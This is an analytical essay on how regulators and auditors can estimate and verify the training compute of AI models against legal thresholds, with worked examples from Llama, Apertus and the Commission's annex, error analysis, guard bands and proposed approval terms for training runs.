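The argument from simplicity depends on the counting rule. The researchers say that only an operation count can separate techniques that a rule treats differently, and they advise regulators against writing such rules. The Commission's rule nevertheless excludes recomputation, evaluations and public synthetic data, so by the researchers' reasoning a provider in the EU needs an operation count. The researchers' concern for trade secrets also carries less weight in the EU, because the AI Act already requires providers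 to document the design of their models for the authorities.

Their point about verification is stronger. A developer with full records can count operations to within about 5%, but an auditor has few ways to confirm the token count from outside. It is probably best to declare the operation count as the total and check it against hardware records, getting as many of those records as possible from someone other than the developer.

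### An agreement: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, the hardware estimate is:

(30.84 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The operation count was 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP with attention included. The hardware estimate is 16% higher than the first figure and 8% higher than the second, which is close for a method that relies on an assumed utilisation.

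Meta's utilisation figures help explain the remaining difference. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports an MFU of 38–43% for different stages, and more than 90% effective training time over one 54-day period. An MFU of 41% and an effective training time of 90% give 4.05 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly the same as the detailed count. This match suggests that the reported hours are consistent with the reported speed and downtime, but it doesn't confirm the token count, because the MFU comes from Meta's own formula.

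NVIDIA's benchmark instructions for the same model also give a count of 2.17 × 10^16 operations per training sequence. With 8,192 tokens per sequence, that is 2.65 × 10^12 per token, or 4.1 × 10^25 for Meta's 15.6 trillion tokens. NVIDIA appears to count each token's attention to all tokens in the sequence, including later ones, so its figure should be slightly high. The figure is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it uses Meta's design and token count, so it would repeat any error in them.

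The parameters, the tokens and the hours all come from Meta, but the agreement does show that a false total would have required false hours or an unusual utilisation. To exceed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in these hours, the run would have needed to average 91% of the 16-bit peak, which is implausible, or 46% of the 8-bit peak, which is possible in principle. To fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it would have needed to average about 9% of the 16-bit peak.

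It is harder to rule out a moderate understatement. Suppose Meta had declared 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the same hours. That would imply a utilisation of 14%, which seems suspiciously low for such an expensive run, but the published figures for one of Meta's smaller models imply the same value:

| Model | Tokens | H100-hours | Operation count (6ND), FLOP | Hardware estimate at 40%, FLOP | Utilisation that would make them equal |
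|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Up to 9 trillion | 370,000 | 6.6 × 10^22 | 5.3 × 10^23 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Up to 9 trillion | 460,000 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 6.6 × 10^23 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 15 trillion | 1.46 million | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | About 15 trillion | 7.0 million | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion | 30.84 million | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^25 | 35% |

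The gap between the two estimates grows from a factor of 1.2 for the largest model to a factor of 8 for the smallest. The simple formula omits attention and so undercounts small models more than large ones, which explains part of the pattern. The reported hours may also include work other than pre-training. But poor utilisation probably explains most of the gap, since a company has less reason to optimise a cheap run. A developer that wanted to hide compute could therefore blame poor utilisation for a low total, and an auditor without chip counters would find that hard to disprove.

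### An open run: Apertus 70B

Apertus 70B is a language model from a group of Swiss public institutions, which released its weights, code and training data. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report, gives 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP for training on 15 trillion tokens. It also reports about 6 million GPU-hours, excluding failures and downtime, and says the run took about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs and used 5 GWh of energy. The GPUs were part of NVIDIA's GH200 modules and have the same peak 16-bit throughput as the H100.

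| Method | Calculation | Estimate, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Reported total | | 6.7 × 10^24 |
| Simple operation count | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Reported GPU-hours | 6 million hours at 40% | 8.5 × 10^24 |
| Cluster and duration | 4,096 GPUs × 90 days at 40% | 1.26 × 10^25 |
| Energy, at the report's 560 watts per module | 8.9 million hours at 40% | 1.27 × 10^25 |
| Energy, treated as a facility's meter reading for H100s | 3.6 million hours at 40% | 5.2 × 10^24 |

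The simple count is 7% below the reported total, and attention can explain the difference. The original Apertus models trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. If the model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, which is a common shape at this size, attention between all tokens would add 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, bringing the total to 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

The estimate from GPU-hours is 27% above the reported total, and the two would match at a utilisation of 32%. The estimate from the cluster and duration is almost twice the reported total because it counts all 8.8 million hours that 4,096 GPUs supply in 90 days, while the first estimate counts 6 million. Utilisation averaged over the 8.8 million hours would be only 21%. An outsider who knew only the cluster's size and the dates would probably place Apertus above the EU's threshold, even though the operation count is well below it.

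The energy figure adds no evidence, because it was calculated rather than metered. Multiplying 4,096 modules by 90 days and an assumed 560 watts gives 5 GWh. Converting that back to hours returns the cluster size times the duration, which is why those two rows of the table match almost perfectly.

The last row contains two mistakes. It subtracts electricity for cooling and other equipment from the 5 GWh, which covers only the modules, and it uses the power per chip of a different server. Yet the result is only 23% below the reported total, closer than the correct conversion of the same figure. An auditor who stopped at the first agreement would have accepted it.

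The best evidence for the Apertus total comes from the project's openness, which lets anyone count the parameters in the released weights, run the tokeniser on the released data, and repeat some of the training steps to check how many operations they take. An auditor with access from the developer could run the same checks on a closed model, and would learn more from them than from comparing two summary figures.

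The model's successor shows how a large gap can arise without anyone hiding anything. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes further training of the 70B model on about 2.0 trillion tokens and of its 8B version on about 4.0 trillion, followed by a shorter stage on long sequences. Without that last stage, the operation count for the additional training is:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2.0 × 10^12) + 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (4.0 × 10^12) = 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP

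The project logged about 2 million of its roughly 9 million allocated GPU-hours. At 40% utilisation, the logged hours give 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the allocated hours give 1.3 × 10^25. A regulator who knew only the allocation would find a gap of more than tenfold, which would be evidence of non-compliance by Erben and colleagues' standard.

Some of the differences have documented causes. The team restarted one stage of the 8B model's training because of a bad learning rate and missing data. If the discarded attempt had run to completion, it would have used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 4% of the operation count. The team also halved the 70B model's token budget to free chips for its next project, so a forecast from the original plan would have been about twice the final total. An auditor can find such causes only if the developer keeps a history of the run as well as its totals.

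### A disagreement: the Commission's Model H

In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission estimates the training compute of eight unnamed models to justify its 10^23 FLOP criterion for a general-purpose model. The highest estimate is 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for "Model H", a language model with a billion parameters. The Commission calculated this figure from 370,000 H100-hours, assuming 50% utilisation.

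Model H is almost certainly Llama 3.2 1B. Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, the model's information page, reports exactly 370,000 hours on H100s with 80 GB of memory, the same hours and hardware as in the annex. It also gives the inputs for an operation count, which are 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion tokens:

6 × (1.23 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12) = 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

The Commission's estimate is almost ten times as high as the operation count, and the two figures fall on opposite sides of the 10^23 line. Using the operation count would move Model H from the highest of the eight estimates to the lowest. Averaging the two figures would not help, because their geometric mean (2.1 × 10^23) and harmonic mean (1.2 × 10^23) are both above the line, and the utilisation that put the higher estimate above it is something the Commission had no measurement of.

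Low utilisation is the most likely explanation for the disagreement. The two estimates would match if utilisation were 5%, a tenth of the value the Commission assumed, and the table of Llama models shows utilisation falling steadily as the models get smaller.

A larger token count could also close the gap, but it would have to be about 89 trillion tokens, ten times the maximum that Meta reports.

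Pruning is another possible explanation for the gap. Meta made the model by removing parameters from a larger one, and the simple formula would undercount the compute if the model had been larger during part of the training. But to account for the whole gap, the model would have needed an average of 12 billion parameters over all 9 trillion tokens, almost ten times its final size.

Distillation may have contributed indirectly, by slowing the training. During pre-training, the model learned partly from the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B and 70B assigned to each possible next token. Meta separately lists the time spent generating these probabilities, 86,000 hours for the 1B and 3B models together, so it isn't part of the 370,000. The 3B model needed 2.6 times as many operations as the 1B model for the same number of tokens, yet took only 24% more hours. Something other than the models' own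 arithmetic must have taken up much of the time, possibly loading the probabilities.

The hours for the teacher models also limit how many tokens they could have processed. Running both teachers on one token takes about 1.56 × 10^11 operations, so even at the H100's 16-bit peak, 86,000 hours would be enough for only about 2 trillion tokens. Unless Meta used 8-bit arithmetic or ran only the smaller teacher on most of the data, the two teachers can't have processed more than a fraction of the 9 trillion tokens.

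The Commission's estimate is therefore far too high as a measure of the operations in this run, but the model could still be above 10^23. With 16 layers and a width of 2,048, attention would raise the count to 8.1 × 10^22 if all the sequences had 8,192 tokens. If about 9% of the tokens came in sequences of 131,072, the total would pass 10^23.

Counting the teachers' compute could have the same effect. At 40% utilisation, the 86,000 hours come to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and adding even half of that would bring the 1B model's total to about 1.3 × 10^23. Erben and colleagues would count this compute. For the 10^23 criterion, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, and it doesn't say whether running a teacher qualifies.

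The Commission's cumulative rule also counts the compute used to train the larger model that was pruned, though that rule applies to the 10^25 threshold. If the larger model was Llama 3.1 8B, it would add 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, for a total of 7.9 × 10^23. That total is only about 20% above the Commission's 6.5 × 10^23. The similarity is a coincidence, because the total includes the training of a different model and the Commission's figure is based on a utilisation that was ten times too high.

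The mistake doesn't undermine the choice of 10^23. Six of the other seven models have estimates between 10^23 and 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and five of those six estimates come from operation counts. The sixth, for an image model, also relies on the assumed 50% utilisation, and would fall below 10^23 if the actual utilisation was under 46%.

### Inferring compute from test scores

An auditor who doesn't trust any of the developer's records can test the model itself. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use test scores to spot-check models whose declared compute is clearly below the threshold. If a model performs much better than others with the same declared compute, the developer may have understated the total.

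The scores in *Apertus* allow a rough trial of the idea. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B took about 7.2 × 10^23 and 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects, they scored 63.4% and 75.9%. Apertus 70B scored 65.2%, which is 14% of the way from the lower score to the higher. Assuming that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the estimate is:

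(7.2 × 10^23) × (6.3 × 10^24 / 7.2 × 10^23)^0.14 = 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a seventh of the reported total. The next table shows the same calculation with other scores, and for Qwen2.5-7B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba trained on about 18 trillion tokens.

| Scores used | Apertus 70B, FLOP | Qwen2.5-7B, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six language tests | 7.9 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^23 |
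| Average of seven tests of factual knowledge | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| MMLU alone | 1.0 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| Total from counting operations | 6.7 × 10^24 | 8.2 × 10^23 |

The estimate from the language tests is close for Apertus, but probably by luck. The two Llama models' averages on those tests differ by only 1.9 points despite a ninefold difference in compute, so a one-point change in another model's average would change its estimate by a factor of about three. On HellaSwag, one of the six tests, the larger Llama model scored 56.5% and the smaller one 60.0%, so an estimate based on that test alone would go down as a model's score went up.

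Epoch AI's curves, fitted to many models and tests, are much better than a line through two models. Epoch AI also checks whether the results hold when it leaves some scores out, and adds any evidence about the developer's hardware. But the main difficulty remains however much data it uses, because models differ in how much they gain from the same compute. Judging by its MMLU score, Qwen2.5-7B seems to have used almost four times its actual compute. A regulator who suspected underreporting because of that score would have been wrong. A developer can also raise a score without much compute by training on questions like those in the test.

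A low score is even less informative. If the developer of Apertus 70B had declared 10^24 FLOP, its MMLU score would have appeared to confirm the figure, and an auditor relying on that test would have missed more than 80% of the compute.

Test scores don't depend on the developer's account of the run. But fitting the curve requires models with known compute, and most of those totals come from parameter and token counts that other developers disclosed. If developers commonly left out the same operations, such as those used to generate synthetic data, an estimate based on their models would leave them out too.

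## Deciding whether a run crossed a threshold or exceeded its approved size

An estimate of training compute is a range. If the whole range lies on one side of a legal threshold such as 10^25 FLOP, the error in the estimate doesn't affect the decision. If the range includes the threshold, someone has to decide how much doubt to accept and who should bear it.

### Combining errors as ratios

Most estimates of training compute come from multiplying several uncertain numbers, so their errors multiply too. If the accelerator-hours are 20% too high and the assumed speed is 40% too high, the total is 68% too high, because 1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68. Expressing errors as factors instead of percentages also puts overestimates and underestimates on the same scale. Estimates of twice and half the true total are both off by a factor of two, but as percentages they are 100% too high and 50% too low.

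Independent errors combine like this:

combined factor = exp(√((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …))

Here f₁ and f₂ are the error factors of the inputs, all at the same confidence level. The logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and the rest of the calculation is the same as squaring and adding percentages. For errors of a few per cent, the two methods give almost the same answer.

Suppose an auditor uses a developer's job logs to estimate a run at 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The auditor is 90% confident that the hours are right to within a factor of 1.2, and that the speed the chips reached is right to within a factor of 1.4. The second factor allows for a utilisation of 30–50% and some doubt about the number format. The combined error is:

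exp(√(0.182² + 0.336²)) = 1.47

The range is therefore 8.9 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes the EU's threshold.

The auditor then makes two more estimates, one from cloud invoices and one from an electricity meter. Both also come to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, with errors of the same size. If the three estimates were independent, averaging them would divide the error's logarithm by √3 and reduce the error factor from 1.47 to 1.25. The range would shrink to between 1.04 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the auditor could conclude that the run had crossed the threshold.

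But the three estimates use the same assumed speed. Averaging reduces only the error in the hours:

exp(√((0.182 / √3)² + 0.336²)) = 1.42

The correct range is 9.1 × 10^24 to 1.85 × 10^25 FLOP, so the two extra estimates have hardly helped and the case is still undecided.

Seismologists had the same problem when they checked compliance with a 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) considers methods that are each uncertain by a factor of two. Combining two independent methods reduces the factor to 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5, but any error the methods share remains. The main shared error came from geology, because rock under the Soviet test site carried seismic waves more strongly than rock under Nevada, where American scientists had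 calibrated their formulas. Calibrating with explosions of known size at the Soviet site would have removed most of this error. An auditor can calibrate in a similar way by having the developer rerun a few training steps with a known operation count on the same cluster.

### How accurate each method is

The table below gives rough errors for each method. "Measured" means someone compared the method's estimates with a more accurate figure. "Judgement" means the error comes from worked examples or expert opinion.

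| Method | Full records | Some records | Public information only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation count | About 5% (judgement) | Factor of 2–3 without the token count (judgement) | Factor of 3–30 (judgement) |
| Hardware estimate | 2–12% on average for large jobs, using chip counters (measured) | Factor of 1.4 with exact hours and an assumed speed (judgement) | Factor of 3 from cluster size and dates (measured for one run, Beam) |
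| Cloud invoices | As for the hardware estimate, if the invoices list hours | Factor of 1.5 from the amount paid (judgement) | An upper limit at best |
| Electricity | 10–15% in a test with two GPUs (measured) | About 30% from a meter on the cluster (judgement) | An upper limit at best |
| Test scores | Not needed | Factor of 2.2 on average (measured) | Factor of 2.2 on average (measured) |

The figure for test scores comes from Epoch AI, which hid the known totals of several models and estimated them from their scores. In 90% of cases the error was between a factor of 1.1 and a factor of 5. Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took 6.3 × 10^24, so both were below the EU's threshold. The estimates from their test scores were 1.5 × 10^25 and 2.0 × 10^25, so a regulator relying on them would have placed both models above it.

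Measured errors aren't always more reliable than judgements. The electricity test was very small, and the comparisons for test scores could only use models whose compute was already known. Errors might be larger for a developer with something to hide.

### The tolerances in use

The European Commission lets providers use any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% "of the reported estimate". If a provider reports 10^25 FLOP, the true total may be anywhere from 7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25. To find the undecided zone around the threshold, one has to turn this around and ask which reported estimates are compatible with a true total of exactly 10^25:

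10^25 / 1.3 = 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP

10^25 / 0.7 = 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP

Any estimate between these two values has a margin that includes the threshold. If the margin were 30% of the true total, the range of such estimates would run from 7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25. A provider's reported estimate of 7.5 × 10^24 would fall inside that range, but it is outside the Commission's.

The Commission doesn't specify how confident the provider must be that the error is within 30%, which can matter as much as the percentage. The Office of Technology Assessment shows that an estimate accurate to within a factor of 2 at 95% confidence is accurate to within a factor of about 1.3 at 50% confidence. So if a provider thinks its estimate has a 50% chance of being within 30%, its 95% range runs from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate.

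The Frontier Model Forum's 5% limit applies to simplifications, such as ignoring the operations that add biases or normalise the values between layers, and not to the total error. The Forum's examples all leave operations out, so they all make the estimate too low. If the simplifications left out the full 5%, an estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP would correspond to a true total of about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP.

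Epoch AI's confidence labels allow for much larger errors, because it works mainly from public information. Each model gets one label for its compute, parameters and data set, based on the least certain of the three, so the compute figure can be more certain than the label suggests. A single missing detail can lower the label. MedBERT's developers reported training their medical language model for a week on one GPU, but didn't report which type of arithmetic they used. The type of arithmetic could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

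| Tolerance | What it covers | Undecided zone around 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 5% | Simplifications in the count | 9.5 × 10^24 to 1.05 × 10^25 |
| European Commission, 30% of the reported estimate | All errors | 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, "confident" (factor of 3) | All errors, at 90% confidence | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, "likely" (factor of 10) | All errors, at 90% confidence | 10^24 to 10^26 |
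| Epoch AI, "speculative" (factor of 31) | All errors, at 90% confidence | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 |

For the American threshold of 10^26, every figure in the last column is ten times as high. With a speculative estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the actual total could be below the European threshold or above the American one.

### How many models are near the threshold

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly announced models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and had given numerical estimates for 25 of them. Six of these estimates are within the Commission's 30% zone, and 14 are within a factor of three of the threshold, including Grok-2, whose estimate is exactly three times the threshold. Epoch AI listed another 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't confidently rule out.

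The six closest cases show how small a change can matter:

| Model | Estimate, FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Reported by the developer |
| Inflection-2.5 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Developer's comparison with GPT-4, adjusted by Epoch AI |
| Aramco Metabrain AI | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | Training cost and a cloud company's prices |
| Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |
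| GLM-4 (0116) | 1.2 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |

Inflection rounded its figure for Inflection-2 to two digits, so the true total could be on either side of the threshold. The company said Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10^24. Epoch AI raised this to 1.0 × 10^25 because the model outperformed Inflection-2 and had probably used at least as much compute. That adjustment is reasonable for a research database, but a regulator would need better evidence before imposing duties on the company. Epoch AI's estimate for Mistral Large would fall to 9.6 × 10^24 if the price per chip-hour were 15% higher than it assumed.

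Better records would settle some of these cases. If the developer of Pangu Ultra could confirm its total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to within 5%, even the low end of that range would be above the threshold. But if a run's true total were 1.001 × 10^25 FLOP, no realistic improvement in records would be enough to determine which side of the threshold it was on.

Estimates for the same run can also fall on opposite sides of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the model's test scores. The central estimate from the model's cluster and training time, assuming 40% utilisation, is four times as high, at 2.6 × 10^26. More such cases are likely, since Epoch AI projects over 200 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2030.

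### Why the harmonic mean favours the lower estimate

When an operation count and a hardware estimate fall on opposite sides of a threshold, averaging them may seem a fair compromise. But the harmonic mean that Erben and colleagues recommend is always closer to the lower estimate. If a is the lower estimate and b the higher, the harmonic mean is:

2ab / (a + b) = 2a / (1 + a/b)

The denominator is greater than 1, so the harmonic mean is always less than 2a, twice the lower estimate, no matter how high the other estimate is. If a developer's lower estimate is under 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the harmonic mean will therefore be below the EU's threshold.

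| Lower estimate | Higher estimate | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 9.9 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^25 |
| 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 4.9 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 8.8 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

In every row, the harmonic mean is below 10^25 and the geometric mean is above it. In the last row, which is the most worrying, the two estimates differ by a factor of 9.2, just under the tenfold gap that the researchers would treat as evidence of non-compliance. A developer could understate its token count by that much, avoid an accusation and still end up below the threshold.

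The lower estimate is sometimes better. For the Beam model, an outsider's hardware estimate was about three times too high because the outsider assumed far too high a utilisation. But the researchers don't give this as their reason, and their rule for choosing a peak speed when models share a chip errs in the other direction.

A better average would weight each estimate by its accuracy. The standard method is to weight the logarithm of each estimate by 1 / (ln f)², where f is its error factor. An operation count accurate to 5% would then get 98% of the weight against a hardware estimate accurate to a factor of 1.4. Because the average would nearly equal the operation count, an auditor may as well use the count and investigate any gap that the two errors can't explain.

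### Moving the line

Engineers who test products against a limit have standard ways of handling measurement error. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, distinguishes a tolerance limit on the true value, which nobody can know exactly, from an acceptance limit on the measured value. The gap between the two limits is called a guard band.

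If the two limits are the same, the rule is called simple acceptance, or shared risk. It is easy to apply, but an item measured very close to the limit has up to a 50% chance of being on the wrong side. Users of this rule usually also agree on a maximum measurement error. The Commission's approach is similar, since a provider compares its estimate directly with 10^25 and the estimate must be accurate to within 30%.

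A guard band reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. With an acceptance limit below the threshold, a run that is really above it is less likely to escape. With an acceptance limit above the threshold, an accusation is less likely to be false. OIML illustrates the second case with speeding tickets. A radar has a standard error of 2% of the measured speed, and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded 100 km/h. On a normal distribution, 99.9% corresponds to 3.09 standard errors:

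100 / (1 − 0.02 × 3.09) = 107 km/h

The police would therefore issue tickets only from 107 km/h.

The same reasoning works for training compute, with ratios instead of percentages. The next table assumes that the logarithms of the errors are normally distributed and that the auditor has no other evidence about the run. The first column gives the factor within which 90% of the errors fall, which leaves a 5% chance of a larger error in each direction.

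| Error factor | 95% sure the run was below 10^25 | 95% sure it was above | 99.9% sure it was above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | Up to 9.5 × 10^24 | From 1.05 × 10^25 | From 1.10 × 10^25 |
| 1.4 | Up to 7.1 × 10^24 | From 1.4 × 10^25 | From 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 3 | Up to 3.3 × 10^24 | From 3 × 10^25 | From 7.9 × 10^25 |

An auditor with full records could prove a breach to the police's standard with a figure 10% above the threshold, but an outsider with a "confident" estimate would need a figure almost eight times the threshold.

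The auditor usually has other evidence. OIML points out that wrong decisions are more common when many items are close to the limit. Developers have a reason to plan runs just under 10^25, so a regulator should expect more close cases than chance would produce.

### Who should bear the doubt

There are good reasons to make the developer bear the doubt, since it has the best records and can reduce the error much more easily than anyone else. If doubt worked in the developer's favour, developers would benefit from keeping bad records. In the table above, if a developer's records left an error of a factor of three, the regulator could estimate a run at 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP and still not be 95% sure of a breach. With good records, the regulator would be 95% sure at any estimate from 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP up. Missing a breach also defeats the purpose of the threshold, because a model that may pose systemic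 risk reaches the market without the required safety measures.

On the other hand, a false alarm imposes those duties on a company that doesn't owe them and uses up the regulator's time. Erben and colleagues warn that wide coverage could hold back smaller developers and that the authorities could struggle to assess so many models. Their projections of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to more than 2,000.

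Missing a run just above the threshold is also less serious than it sounds, because a model trained with 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 9.5 × 10^24. If a model below the threshold seems dangerous, the European Commission can designate it as posing systemic risk on other grounds. The Commission can correct a miss this way only if someone notices the model.

The costs can determine where to draw the line. If F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss, acting is the cheaper choice when the probability that the run was above the threshold exceeds:

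F / (F + M)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should act once the probability that the run crossed the threshold reaches 20%. With an error factor of 1.4, that corresponds to an estimate of about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss, the regulator should wait until the probability reaches 95%, which corresponds to an estimate of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

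The relative harm of acting wrongly and wrongly failing to act depends on what the regulator is about to do. Asking for token logs places little burden on the developer, so an estimate well below the threshold can justify it. Requiring a notification is a greater burden but still modest compared with the risk, and the developer can avoid the duty by producing better records. A fine is a serious penalty, and the case for waiting until the evidence is clear is as good as it is for speeding tickets. It therefore seems best to resolve doubt against the developer when deciding whether to require disclosure, but in the developer's favor when deciding whether to punish.

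The nuclear treaty shows what can happen without this distinction. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. In 1987 the Reagan administration reported that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. But by the same methods, about as many American tests appeared to exceed the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment explains that about half of tests at exactly 150 kilotons should measure slightly higher. Statistical studies of the whole series concluded that the Soviet Union was complying.

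A cheat can't exploit random error, because nobody can predict whether the next measurement will be too high or too low. Each further violation also raises the chance that at least one will be obvious. But a cheat who knows the direction of a systematic error can exploit it every time, and much of the error in hardware estimates is systematic. If a regulator always assumes 40% utilisation and a developer knows that its chips reach 55%, the developer can train with 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and appear to have used 9.5 × 10^24. Repeating the estimate would not reveal the error, so the regulator would have to measure the utilisation.

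### Checking a run against its approved size

A reviewer who approved a run at 3 × 10^25 FLOP needs to know how large an overrun the evidence can reveal. To avoid false accusations, the reviewer needs a guard band above the approved size. A true overrun must then be large enough that even an unlucky low estimate exceeds the guard band. If the chances of a false accusation and a missed overrun are each to be 5%, an overrun is reliably detectable only if the run used at least the approved compute multiplied by the square of the error factor.

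| Evidence | Error factor | Estimate needed to conclude there was an overrun | Overrun the reviewer would detect 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation count from full records | 1.05 | 5% above the approved size | 10% |
| Chip counters, for a large run | 1.12 | 12% above | 25% |
| Exact hours with an assumed speed | 1.4 | 40% above | Almost double the approved size |
| Public information, "confident" | 3 | 3 times the approved size | 9 times |
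| Test scores | 5 | 5 times | 25 times |

Suppose the developer used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, a third more than approved. Full records or chip counters would almost certainly reveal the excess. With exact hours and an assumed speed, the reviewer would need an estimate of at least 4.2 × 10^25 to conclude that the run exceeded its approved size, and would get one about 40% of the time. The other two methods would be practically useless.

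The reviewer should approve quantities that are easy to check, as well as a total. At 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak, a run approved at 3 × 10^25 FLOP would take 21 million chip-hours, and one that reached 4 × 10^25 would take 28 million. The logged hours would then be a third higher than planned. If the developer's plan and final records assume the same speed, any error in that speed cancels when the reviewer compares them, so the reviewer doesn't need to know the true utilisation. But the developer could fit the larger run into 21 million hours by raising utilisation to 53%, so the approval should also cover the number of parameters and tokens. For a dense model with 250 billion parameters, 3 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to 20 trillion tokens and 4 × 10^25 to almost 27 trillion.

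Developers can supply these figures in advance. Erben and colleagues expect that, shortly before pre-training, a developer will have its chip allocation, its expected utilisation from smaller experiments, the size of its data set, and minimum and maximum training times. A reviewer could turn them into terms like these:

| Term | Example for a run approved at 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Counting rule | All training of the final model, including attention and reinforcement learning; synthetic data on a separate line; no recomputation or steps lost in crashes |
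| Planned quantities | 250 billion active parameters, 20 trillion tokens and 21 million H100-hours, with separate allowances for attention and later stages |
| Records | Token logs for every stage, job logs with the purpose of each job, chip counters saved at least every 30 seconds, and regular checkpoints |
| Tolerance | 5% for an operation count from full records, at 90% confidence |
| Missing records | The reviewer uses the high end of the estimate |
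| Changes | The developer asks for approval before exceeding the planned tokens or hours |

The rule on missing records removes the reward for keeping bad ones.

The reviewer also has to decide whether to forgive small overruns. According to van der Vink and Paine, the nuclear treaties allowed one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year because designers couldn't predict a weapon's exact yield, a provision known as the "whoops" clause. The case for such a clause is weaker for AI training, because a developer can watch the token count rise over several months and stop at any step, whereas nobody can stop a nuclear explosion when it reaches 150 kilotons. Some leeway on chip-hours is reasonable, since crashes may force the developer to repeat work and use more hours than planned. But crashes don't explain why the final model trained on 27 trillion tokens when the reviewer had approved 20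 trillion.
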